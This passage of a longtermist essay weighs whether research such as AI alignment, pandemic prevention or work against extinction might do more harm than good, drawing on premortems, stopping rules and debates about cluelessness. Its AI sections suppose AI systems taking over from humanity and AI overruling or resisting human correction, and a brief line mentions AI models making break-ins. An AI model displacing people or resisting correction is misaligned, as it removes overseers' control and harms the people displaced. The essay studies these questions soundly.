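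Critics who bet against the project wouldn't solve this, because $100,000 is the correct price for the shares. Careful funders can't solve it alone either, since the price depends on whichever funder will eventually pay the most. Funders could agree to pay only for projects that looked good beforehand, but people tend to overestimate how wise a gamble was once it has paid off.

A commenter suggested making founders put down a deposit that they lose if the project does harm. In the example, a deposit of about $111,000 would remove the expected profit. But rare disasters require much larger deposits. If the chance of serious harm is 1% and the chance of a $1 million reward is still 10%, the deposit has to be $10 million. Another suggestion was compulsory insurance, which would make investors pay for risks in advance. No insurer could cover a pandemic, though, and nobody could make a claim after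 human extinction.

The people building one such market replied that they had spent most of a year thinking about these risks. They pointed out that prizes already reward success without penalizing harm, and that anyone with money can offer one. They also thought the benefits were large, since investors could find good projects that funders would never hear about. These arguments make a fair case for impact markets where the worst outcome is wasted money, but a much weaker one for dangerous research, because the market would pay for exactly the projects that careful funders had turned down.

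Ordinary research careers have a milder version of the same problem. A scientist whose risky paper leads to a breakthrough may win a professorship, while one whose paper makes a catastrophe slightly more likely will probably never find out. A scientist's reputation suffers when the harm comes quickly and is easy to trace to them, but harm to the far future is usually slow and hard to trace.

### Imagining failure in advance

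The safeguard with the most experimental evidence is the premortem. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, and they take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered them all. Then the leader changes the plan. Christiano did a premortem of his own career when he listed ways his research might turn out to have been bad for the world.

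*The premortem* reviews the evidence for the method and finds it thin. In a 1989 experiment, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had already happened, but nobody checked whether the reasons were any good. People often misreport this result as showing that the method makes predictions 30% more accurate.

Later experiments are more useful. In one, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak, and a premortem reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In another, teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Experts judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the rare, severe problems that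 had surprised the planners of the real project behind the exercise.

Other results are less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes four studies with 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, pursuing health goals or solving anagrams. Doing a premortem made people less overconfident, but they tended to blame their imagined failure on bad luck or other things outside their control, and they did no more than other participants to improve their results. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) reports a failed attempt to repeat an earlier finding that students became more realistic after listing reasons they might do badly in an exam.

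None of these experiments measured whether a project did less harm in the end. A premortem is still worth holding because it takes only an hour or so and seems to help teams notice risks, but it doesn't prove that a project is safe. People asked why a project failed will mostly think of missed deadlines and lost funding, so a longtermist team also needs to imagine that the project achieved everything they wanted and still left the world worse off.

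### Outside review

People who have spent years on a project are badly placed to judge whether it should exist. Armstrong notes that when critics challenged researchers who were making flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied partly on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Useful reviewers understand the work but don't depend on it for their income or reputation.

Gavin Leech, an AI researcher, proposed an audit of AI alignment organisations that would protect their secrets. An auditor would interview staff in confidence and publish only five facts about each organisation:

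1. whether it has a process for managing accidental harm;
2. whether anyone independent has checked that process;
3. whether it has ever cut back a project as a result;
4. whether dangerous capabilities were the reason;
5. whether the auditor believes that its projects do more good than harm.

The auditor would also report any refusal to take part. Leech acknowledged that staff might give too favourable an account, and that members of a small community might go easy on their friends, so he suggested auditing the auditors too. The first four facts are more valuable than the fifth because an auditor can check them against records. The fifth is one more person's guess about the far future, although an auditor who had seen many organisations might guess better than most.

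Evidence that review prevents harm comes mostly from individual cases. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins about a day after it started looking. That review came too late to prevent them, but it shows how much a team can miss because nobody has told it to look.

### Training, small steps and stopping rules

80,000 Hours suggests spending one to three years in a field before leading a risky project, and longer in highly technical areas. It made an exception for emergencies such as COVID-19, when useful volunteers couldn't wait a year. Training should prevent mistakes experienced colleagues already know about, such as publicising a weakness they have been keeping quiet. It won't correct a mistake the whole field is making, and it may spread that mistake to newcomers. 80,000 Hours also warns that experts in many fields predict little better than chance, and recommends looking for advisers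 with a good record of similar judgements.

Small steps are valuable when people can learn from them. Suppose a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, so that its expected value is zero. A team first runs a pilot a tenth of the size, which shows correctly whether the project is good or bad 80% of the time, and continues only if the result looks good. The expected value rises to

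0.5 × (1 + 0.8 × 9) − 0.5 × (1 + 0.2 × 9) = 2.7.

If the pilot predicts whether the project will do good no better than a coin toss, the expected value goes back to zero. Pilots therefore work well for a training course, where organisers can see within a year what the students do next, and badly for an argument about the next million years. Some steps, such as hiring quickly, are hard to undo even when they look small.

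A stopping rule commits a team to end or pause a project if a specified event happens. The best time to write one is before the project starts, because staff will later have jobs to protect and reasons to think the next result will be better. MIRI gave up its main research project without needing such a rule, but most scientists on the Manhattan Project stayed after the German threat had faded.

A rule is much weaker if the people it restrains can rewrite it. Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this stopping rule under competitive pressure. Clinical trials handle this better because an independent committee often monitors the results and can recommend ending a trial early. A funder could similarly release money in stages and have an outside reviewer decide whether the team has met the conditions for the next one. Nobody has tested this in longtermist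 research, so, as with training and small steps, the case for it rests on reasoning and on experience in other fields.

### The cost of caution

All these safeguards take time, stop some good projects as well as bad ones, and can make people too doubtful. INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers can curb overconfidence* reports that some people whose confidence was about right became underconfident when they had to think of reasons they might be wrong.

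In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano warned that this kind of caution could harm AI safety. The alternative to work like his, he wrote, seemed to be a community that deliberately avoids any problem whose solution would make AI more useful, and perhaps avoids engineering altogether. Its members would have little practice at making ideas work, which he expected to cause predictable and possibly huge problems when they finally had to use their safety methods. He has an interest in defending his own research, but the complaint is reasonable.

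Warnings may also put off the wrong people, as 80,000 Hours fears. Suppose a hundred people are planning projects. Fifty are careful and would each do 1 unit of good, while the other fifty are reckless and would each do 1 unit of harm. If a warning puts off 20% of the careful people and 2% of the reckless ones, it prevents 1 unit of harm but also 10 units of good.

The unilateralist's curse makes this worse. The most optimistic person decides whether a harmful project goes ahead, so persuading more cautious people to stay out of the field doesn't stop it, and leaves fewer people who might talk that person out of it. Requirements that apply to everyone avoid some of this problem. For example, a funder that asks every applicant for an outside review will also stop some reckless people, as long as they need its money.

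## Could preventing extinction itself turn out to be harmful?

A project can avoid accidents, pass every outside review and achieve exactly what its founders wanted, and still leave the world worse off if they wanted the wrong thing. Most longtermist research assumes that humanity's survival would be good. Lowering the risk of extinction by an amount *d* is worth

*d* × (value of the future if humanity survives − value of the future if it doesn't),

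so the work does good only if the future with humanity is better than the future without it.

If survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth +1, where most beings flourish, and a 40% chance of one worth −2, where misery far outweighs happiness, its expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2. Extinction would be better if it left an empty universe worth 0. A researcher who cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then make the world 0.002 worse in expectation, even though survival would probably lead to a good future. Her work would be worthwhile if the chance of the good future were above two thirds, or if the bad future were worth more than −1.5. Thorstad argued that longtermists exaggerate the benefit of reducing extinction risk, but reducing it could also do harm in expectation.

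Extinction would also kill the eight billion or so people alive now. That is less than a millionth of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, so their deaths are a decisive reason to prevent extinction only for someone who cares much more about present people than future ones, or who expects the future to be almost exactly neutral overall.

### Happy lives and miserable ones

People who agree about what the future will contain can still disagree about whether that future is worth having. For example, a future might contain 100 units of happiness, all in happy lives, and 10 units of suffering, all in miserable lives.

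| Moral view | Value of this future |
|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally | 100 − 10 = +90 |
| Suffering counts 20 times as much as happiness | 100 − 200 = −100 |
| Creating a happy life is neutral, but creating a miserable one is bad | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Creating any life is neutral | 0 |

Many people think that nobody has a duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but that it would be wrong to have one who was certain to suffer terribly. On that view, the case for preventing extinction depends on how the deaths of people alive today compare with the misery of people not yet born.

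If creating lives is always neutral, only people who already exist matter, and preventing extinction is clearly good. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* notes that leaving out the value of new happy people removes much of the benefit, but that billions of premature deaths would still be a vast harm. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses theories on which humanity's existence is valuable in itself, apart from anyone's welfare. People who accept such a theory have another reason to favour survival, but they must still decide how much misery that value could outweigh.

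### Reasons to expect a good future

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) is the most thorough defence of preventing extinction. It assumes that most of the value at stake lies in futures where humanity or its descendants settle space, because those futures contain by far the most beings.

They begin by imagining that today's world spreads unchanged to other planets. Most people say they are content with their lives. Most farmed animals live on factory farms and probably have lives not worth living. Wild animals' lives may not be worth living either, since most small ones die painfully soon after birth. In their model, the total is positive if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human 85 billion, so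 a cow counts for about 1/28 of a human by the first method and 1/5 by the second. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth of a human by the first method and a thousandth by the second. Nobody knows which method is right, if either is, so this exercise doesn't settle whether the total is positive or negative.

Their main argument is about what powerful beings in the future will want. Those beings might want what we would want after careful reflection, something unrelated, or the exact opposite. The opposite is the least likely, because it is a tiny part of the range of possible aims and because far more people want others to be happy than want them to suffer. So if future beings deliberately create minds to be as happy or as miserable as possible, we should expect many more happy ones.

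The weakness of this argument is that indifference can also cause suffering. Farmers built factory farms to produce cheap meat, not to hurt animals. Suppose future beings spend 1% of their resources on creating happiness, 0.01% on creating suffering, and the rest on other things. The happiness easily outweighs the deliberate suffering. But if each unit of the remaining resources causes even 1% as much suffering as a unit spent on happiness creates happiness, the side effects cancel the whole gain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects could be devastating, but think the deliberate happiness could plausibly outweigh them. They conclude that settling space looks good under most views in which welfare matters, though not under an overwhelming majority.

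Some people argue that survival is worth securing even if the future looks doubtful, because later generations could study the question and decide not to expand. Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, replies that survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones, so the argument already assumes that later generations will choose well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option to stop adds little value, because people wise enough to call off a harmful expansion would probably have expanded in a fairly good way, while cruel or indifferent rulers wouldn't call it off. When they modelled a future whose value probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option added only 0.07.

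Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on the other effects of work against extinction. A pandemic or nuclear war is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might rebuild with worse values or develop AI in a desperate arms race. By their rough estimate, preventing such disasters does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. Because of these benefits, they think that work against extinction is roughly neutral even on the most sceptical moral view they consider. The forecaster Peter Wildeford similarly wrote in a *Discussion Thread* (2025) that much policy work on catastrophic risks deals with many threats short of extinction.

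### Reasons for doubt

Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to care about more kinds of beings. He thinks the expected value of the far future is close to zero. He expects the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account, to keep growing for animals like elephants and chimpanzees. But he sees a significant chance that it will never reach small or strange minds, such as a conscious program that mines asteroids and has no face to show pain.

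Powerful beings might use enormous numbers of these minds for labour, experiments, war games or threats against rivals. If punishment motivates workers better than reward, their owners would have a reason to make them suffer. Many people expect technology to make such cruelty unnecessary, as it may with factory farming. Anthis is less confident, partly because people seem to enjoy having power over others. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) makes the academic case for widening moral concern.

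*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) lists arguments for and against a good future, scores each one and combines the scores by several methods. About 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive. Almost none were highly positive. These percentages show how the totals varied with the method and the scores, so they don't imply a 70% chance of a bad future. Anthis admits that most of the disagreement comes down to intuition. He has a professional interest in the pessimistic answer, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which funded Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article, arguably has an interest in the optimistic one.

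Other writers worry more about a small chance of something far worse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that people usually discuss the future as a choice between extinction and utopia, and overlook that humanity could survive and produce suffering on a cosmic scale. The same organisation's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes between risks of such suffering (s-risks) that somebody intends, for example when a vengeful ruler controls powerful technology, and those that arise because nobody bothers to prevent suffering. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) consider s-risks comparable in severity to extinction.

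Even if the future will almost certainly be good, a small chance of one with vast suffering (an s-risk) can make the expected value of survival negative. If survival has a 99% chance of a future worth +5 and a 1% chance of one worth −1,000, its expected value is 4.95 − 10 = −5.05. If the chance of the terrible future is 0.1% instead, the expected value is about +4. The very worst futures are probably much less likely than the very best, since people will be trying to bring about the best ones. But no one can tell from today's evidence whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%.

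### Survival or quality?

MacAskill thinks longtermists should spend more effort on making the future better if we survive. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) contrasts "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future worth roughly nothing, with "Flourishing", the value of the future if we avoid one, as a share of the best we could achieve. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) models the expected value of the future as roughly the product of the two.

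If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best possible. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Perfecting the future without making survival more likely would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

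This shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how easy it would be to achieve. MacAskill regards that uncertainty as the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority. He suggests preventing a small group from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values, and making better decisions about who controls space and what rights digital beings have. He aims for "viatopia", a state from which society could find its way to an excellent future without anyone choosing a particular utopia now.

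On MacAskill's figures, preventing extinction is still good, so a researcher who concentrates on it misses a chance to do more good. But he also observes that worlds that need saving are more likely to be badly run, which could make the work harmful even if the average future is good. Suppose there is a 60% chance that our civilisation is careful, with a 5% risk of extinction and a future worth +1, and a 40% chance that it is reckless, with a 40% risk of extinction and a future worth −1. The expected value is 0.57 − 0.24 = +0.33. If researchers removed all risk of extinction, it would fall to 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, because most of the futures they saved would be reckless ones. This assumes that reckless civilisations stay reckless, but a narrow escape might make them more careful.

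### Almost getting AI right

Researchers who try to give AI human values could also make the future worse by nearly succeeding. Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, calls this a near miss. An AI that cared about minds like ours but was slightly wrong about what is good for them might fill the universe with such minds, while an AI that cared only about making paperclips would have little reason to.

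His simplest example is an AI that has learned human values perfectly but, because of a stray minus sign, tries to make the world as bad as possible by those values. The better its developers have described what people care about, the worse the result. People do make this kind of mistake. In 2016, a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant to tell colleagues that a suspicious email was illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm. In a milder example, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as it can, and it creates minds with severe mental illness.

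Near misses matter most to people who want to reduce suffering, because there is so little suffering now compared with what an AI could create. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering, an AI that eliminated all of it would prevent only that millionth, while an AI with the goal reversed would add nearly the maximum. Teaching AI to care about suffering would then do net harm if the chance of a reversal were above about one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and hasn't decided whether its conclusion is right.

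There would be almost no risk of a near miss if nobody did any alignment research, and none if the research were perfect. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so whether more research helps depends on which side of the peak we are on. Developers already train AI on human writing and human judgements of its answers, which suggests that even a careless company would build something with a rough grasp of human values. If so, we may already be past the peak, and better research would mostly reduce the risk.

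Partial success is also unlikely to produce one of the worst outcomes. Most ways of misunderstanding human values don't reverse them, and developers can guard against a stray minus sign by having separate teams check each other's work. An AI that got most things right would probably avoid creating the most extreme agony, whereas an indifferent one might run simulations of suffering creatures whenever it found them useful. Tomasik makes this last point himself, and thinks it isn't obvious that near misses carry more risk of suffering overall. He recommends more research on avoiding them, which is a much better response than doing less alignment research in general.

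### If AI takes over instead

An asteroid or a pandemic might leave the universe without any civilisation from Earth (though another species could evolve one later). An AI that displaced humanity might instead spread through space and create new minds. Preventing an AI takeover would therefore affect who shapes the future more than whether a civilisation exists. If an empty universe is worth 0, a future run by humans −0.2, and a future run by a hostile AI −0.5, then preventing a takeover gains 0.3, even though the human future is still worse than an empty universe.

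Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think that pessimists about the future should be especially keen on AI alignment. Schmied reasoned similarly when dismissing the worry that AI safety work would preserve a bad future. But the argument depends on what a misaligned AI would do. If it would leave the universe with almost no sentient beings, stopping it would allow a future run by humans, and the pessimist's original objection would apply again.

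The comparison becomes harder if AI systems have interests. Suppose humans would create a future worth +0.5, and AI systems that took over from them would create one worth +0.7 because the systems were happy and numerous. Preventing the takeover would then lose 0.2, setting aside the harm to the people displaced. Few safety researchers would accept this as a reason to let AI take over. The argument rests on a guess that the systems would be conscious and enjoy their lives. If they felt nothing, the future they built could be worthless, however impressive it was. An AI willing to overthrow humanity might also treat other minds badly.

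AI could also suffer under human control. A future might contain ten billion people whose lives are each worth +1, and ten trillion digital workers whose lives are each worth −0.002. The people's happiness would add up to 10 billion and the workers' misery to −20 billion. In such a future, alignment research could do harm because it succeeded in making those workers obedient. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky asked whether humans would treat AI well, and supported projects to find out what AI systems prefer and to let them leave conversations. These precautions take little effort and guard against a mistake that could otherwise grow with the number of AI systems.

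### Values that nobody can correct

Karnofsky also asked whether AI might be "too loyal to us". An AI that did whatever its owners wanted could preserve their values long after other people had outgrown them. If the rulers of 1700 had had such AI, they might have made slavery permanent. People today could be making moral mistakes that will seem just as obvious to later generations, perhaps about animals or digital minds, and powerful AI might let them lock in unsophisticated values for ever.

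Alignment research could contribute to such harm, because methods for making AI obedient work for whoever controls it. Giving AI its own values and letting it overrule people would also be risky, since those values might be wrong and nobody could correct them afterwards. MacAskill would like advanced AI both to accept correction and to have good, reflective values. That seems sensible, although the two could conflict if the people correcting the AI have bad values. Whether AI obeys people or acts on its own values, it would help to have limits on how much power any one group can gain and rules that let later generations revise earlier decisions.

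### Choosing under uncertainty

Someone who is unsure whether the future will be good can still rule out trying to cause extinction. Extinction would kill everyone alive today and leave nobody to discover if it was a mistake. Anyone who thought they had found an argument for it would also be relying on their own judgement in the kind of case where people are most likely to be wrong.

They can also look for work that helps whichever view is right. Suppose one project only raises the chance of survival, which is worth +10 if the future is good on balance and −10 if it is bad. Another makes the worst futures less likely and is worth +6 in the first case and +8 in the second. The survival project is the better choice only for someone who is more than about 82% confident that the future is good. (This assumes that the units mean the same thing on both views, and philosophers have no agreed way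 to ensure that.)

Work that fits the second description includes designing AI to avoid near misses, preventing destructive conflicts between AI systems, and keeping cruel people away from powerful technology. The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers these targeted projects because broad attempts to change society affect many things at once and could backfire. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic about broad efforts to promote peace and cooperation. Spreading concern for animals and digital minds also looks promising, but it carries risks. Tomasik imagines an animal lover who persuades a friend to care about wild animals. The friend then decides that wild animals' lives are miserable and campaigns to destroy their habitats.

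For a researcher already working to prevent extinction, the type of risk matters. Optimists about humanity's future have reason to support work against AI takeover, and so do pessimists who expect AI to create something even worse than humans would. Preventing pandemics is harder to justify to a pessimist, but most pandemics this work might stop would kill millions of people without ending humanity, and stopping those is good on almost any view.

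## Can anyone tell whether their work helps or harms the far future?

A researcher can be sure that humanity's survival would be good and still not know whether her own work makes it more likely. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that everyone is in this position about nearly everything they do. He began from the fact that many acts are identity-affecting, meaning that they change which people come to exist. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the steps:

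1. Identity-affecting acts, and acts that help to cause them, plausibly have massive and inscrutable effects as a rule.
2. Many of the most morally important acts obviously affect identities, and a very large number of seemingly trivial acts help to cause others that do.
3. So the foreseeable effects of all these acts are a drop in the ocean.

Lenman concluded that consequentialism can't guide anyone. Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) illustrates the worry with a German priest's story about his predecessor, Johann Kühberger. As a boy, Kühberger had supposedly rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

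Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone can't tell whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative.

### When unknown effects cancel

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves argues that we can't dismiss an act's unforeseen effects by assuming that they fade with time or cancel out. The effects of an act that changes who is born don't fade, because it also changes everything those people do and whom they have as children. The good and bad surprises won't add up to roughly nothing either, because the sum of many random steps tends to drift further from zero as the steps accumulate.

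Suppose helping someone across the road does 1 unit of foreseeable good. It also has a million unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to do 1 unit of good or harm. Those effects typically add up to about 800 units in one direction or the other, so the chance that helping turns out better than not helping is only about 50.04%.

The expected value of helping is still +1, because for every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves calls cases like this "simple" and thinks they give nobody a reason to worry.

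Her reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no more evidence for one than for another. Lenman rejected the principle, which does lead to contradictions if applied without limits. For example, the chance that a book of unknown colour is red seems to be a half if the options are red and not red, but a tenth if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle holds. But it plainly holds for a coin we know nothing about, and medical statistics depends on similar assumptions. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Elinor Mason argues that abandoning the principle would mean abandoning practical rationality altogether, so relying on it can't be a special problem for consequentialists.

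### When they don't cancel

Greaves thinks some cases are much harder. In a complex case:

1. there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of another;
2. there are also reasons to think the opposite;
3. it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is bed nets. Saving children from malaria changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that the world has too many people and serious arguments that it has too few. These arguments aren't mirror images of each other, as the stories about dictators are, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes this division into simple and complex cases, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.)

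Much longtermist research could have both good and bad effects, and there is no agreed method for weighing them against each other. For example, a new way to make AI systems safer might prevent an accident, but it might also speed up the development of powerful systems or persuade a company to release one it would have held back.

One response is to stop insisting on a single probability. Suppose a project will do either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm. If the chance that it helps is *p*, its expected value is

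*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

If the evidence doesn't favour any particular probability between 45% and 55%, the researcher can keep the whole range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. The expected value then runs from −0.1 to +0.1, while doing nothing is worth 0. Whether she should go ahead therefore depends on which probability in the range she uses.

She therefore needs a rule for choosing. The best known is the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some other available act has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. Here, neither going ahead nor abstaining has the higher expected value on every probability, so the rule permits both.

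If *p* were exactly 50%, the two options would be tied, and any small extra benefit would be a good enough reason to go ahead. With the range, an extra benefit of 0.05 only shifts the expected value to between −0.05 and +0.15, so the researcher still can't tell whether to go ahead.

### Bed nets or a day with Batman

Mogensen uses this framework to compare two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets and, by the estimate he cites, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child, one of whom spent a day fighting crime in San Francisco alongside an actor dressed as Batman. Effective altruists think the choice is easy. Mogensen argues that it isn't, on these premises:

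1. On any reasonable probabilities, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a rational person's range includes some probabilities on which Make-A-Wish does better.
3. The maximality rule is correct, or at least plausible enough that nobody should draw conclusions that conflict with it.

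If so, a donor who cares only about the impartial good needn't prefer the bed nets to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse. Mogensen supports the second premise by pointing out that studies disagree about whether saving children makes the population grow or shrink. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up invention, and either could slightly change the risk of extinction. If as many future lives are at stake as Bostrom suggests, even a slight change would outweigh the lives of the children saved.

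Mogensen doubts that work aimed directly at the far future escapes this problem, even though long-run effects are its purpose, because nobody can observe whether such work succeeds.

He can't prove that a rational person's range has to be so wide, and appeals to intuition instead. He is inclined to think that effective altruists' usual rankings are correct, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain everyone is.

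### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor can at least list the main things that might happen. Anthony DiGiovanni, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people trying to improve the far future can't do even that, a problem he calls unawareness. They can picture some outcomes only roughly ("AI takes over" covers an empty universe as well as one full of happy minds), and others have never occurred to them. His argument has some historical support. Deflecting asteroids looked purely protective until Sagan and Ostro pointed out that the same technology could aim one at the Earth.

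DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, states the argument as follows:

1. To justify preferring act A to act B on impartial altruistic grounds, it isn't enough that A seems good by some rule of thumb. We have to expect, in some sense, that idealised versions of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of those consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting our idealised selves to rank A above B, below it or level with it. The two acts are then incomparable.
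3. Because of unawareness, if nothing else, our understanding of any two acts is that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified, on these grounds, in preferring any act to any other. The conclusion covers only impartial altruism and similarly far-reaching values, so people can still have good reasons to be honest or compassionate.

DiGiovanni argues that it is implausible to assume the unknown possibilities cancel out exactly just because nobody knows which way they point, since discovering a new possibility should change our view of the ones we haven't discovered yet. A reader called this great news, because anyone who knows the direction of the bias can correct for it. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions at once and it is unclear how to combine it.

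The third premise is the most doubtful. It has to hold for every pair of acts, including funding a vaccine and funding an attack on a hospital. Most people would reject a premise before accepting that impartial altruism can't choose between those two. DiGiovanni answers that people can't perceive an act's total consequences directly, so a strong intuition about them is no better than the reasoning behind it. He is right that intuition is weak evidence about distant consequences, but his premises also rest partly on judgement. He says he is relatively confused about the first one and part of the second.

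### Setting the unknown aside

Many people react to the charity example by ignoring the distant effects and giving to the bed nets. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, try to turn that instinct into a theory. DiGiovanni is one of the four authors. They illustrate the problem with these invented figures:

| Donation | Child saved from malaria | Child granted a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they don't | Chance that resources run out |
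|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 | 30% to 80% |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 | 30% |

Make-A-Wish has an expected value of 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. The expected value of Against Malaria's bed nets ranges from −60 to 15, so neither is clearly better. But only their future effects make them hard to compare. Bracketing means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding on the rest, which here gives 10 for the bed nets and 1 for Make-A-Wish.

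The theory has two versions. In the bottom-up version, the donor sets aside each individual for whom she can't tell which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. In the top-down version, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom she can tell which option is better, and chooses what is best for them. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version, because the bottom-up version can recommend an option that turns out worse whatever happens.

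Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone with such preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Kollin and colleagues respond with a version for sequences of choices that avoids this.

Bracketing, which sets aside the effects we can't weigh, favours helping people soon over trying to shape the far future. That would count against many longtermist careers, though not all, since preventing a pandemic also saves people alive today. But it isn't clear that bracketing supports even this conclusion, because bed nets will be good for some people born centuries from now and bad for others, and the line between effects we can weigh and those we can't may be arbitrary.

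### Why not go with a best guess?

The simplest reply is that a rational person settles on some probability, however she arrives at it, and then chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Greaves mentions a sceptic who says this, and Mogensen calls a similar view the "Naïve Response". Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends precise estimates because he thinks people make better decisions with them. He argues that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so similar guesses about which actions do good should be better than nothing.

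The philosopher Adam Elga's betting example also supports using precise probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 70%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has an expected value of between −$2.50 and +$7.50, so the maximality rule lets someone refuse the first and then the second. Anyone who assigned a single probability to rain would take at least one.

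DiGiovanni answers that any exact figure would be arbitrary. Having to choose doesn't give someone a reason to pick one option over another, since they could choose by tossing a coin. He thinks the claim that precise guesses lead to better decisions is circular here, because judging which decisions were better requires the disputed probabilities.

Forecasting records are the best evidence either side has, but they come from questions that resolve within months or years. They show that people can make useful guesses about the near-term effects of research, such as whether a ministry will adopt a policy. Because nobody has ever checked a guess about the next million years, the records are very weak evidence about whether people can predict longer-term effects.

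### A competition for critics

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for the best criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the bracketing paper.

Elliott Thornley won with an argument that some preferences are justified even if probabilities are imprecise. Suppose one reasonable way of weighing the evidence gives project A a value of +10 and project B a value of −10, while another gives the reverse. Project C gets −1 on both. C is worse than A on one weighing and better on the other, and the same is true of C and B, so C can't be ranked below either project. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 0 on both weighings, which is better than C's −1, so choosing C, at least, is a mistake.

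One judge called this a neat argument but replied in *Results* that being best under one way of weighing the evidence is very weak support for an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option on one view and terrible on another, under which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who tied for second place, objected that the maximality rule is too abrupt, since a single probability in the range can cancel an otherwise clear preference. He suggested measuring how strongly the range favours an option, for example by dividing the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If a project's chance of helping is between 49% and 70%, its expected value runs from −0.02 to +0.40. Compared with doing nothing, it scores 0.19/0.21, or about 0.9, whereas the project at 45% to 55% scores 0. These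 scores seem to match how people feel about the two projects better than the maximality rule does. However, nobody knows exactly where such a range begins and ends.

The judges said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. All three had published work supporting the side the essays attacked, so their verdict shows little more than that the argument still has informed defenders.

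### Do the effects last?

Some longtermists reply that a few effects, such as humanity surviving this century, are predictable because they persist. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) models a project that moves the world into a better state, with a chance *r* each year that some outside event wipes out the difference. On average, the difference lasts about 1/*r* years, or 1,000 years if *r* is 0.1%.

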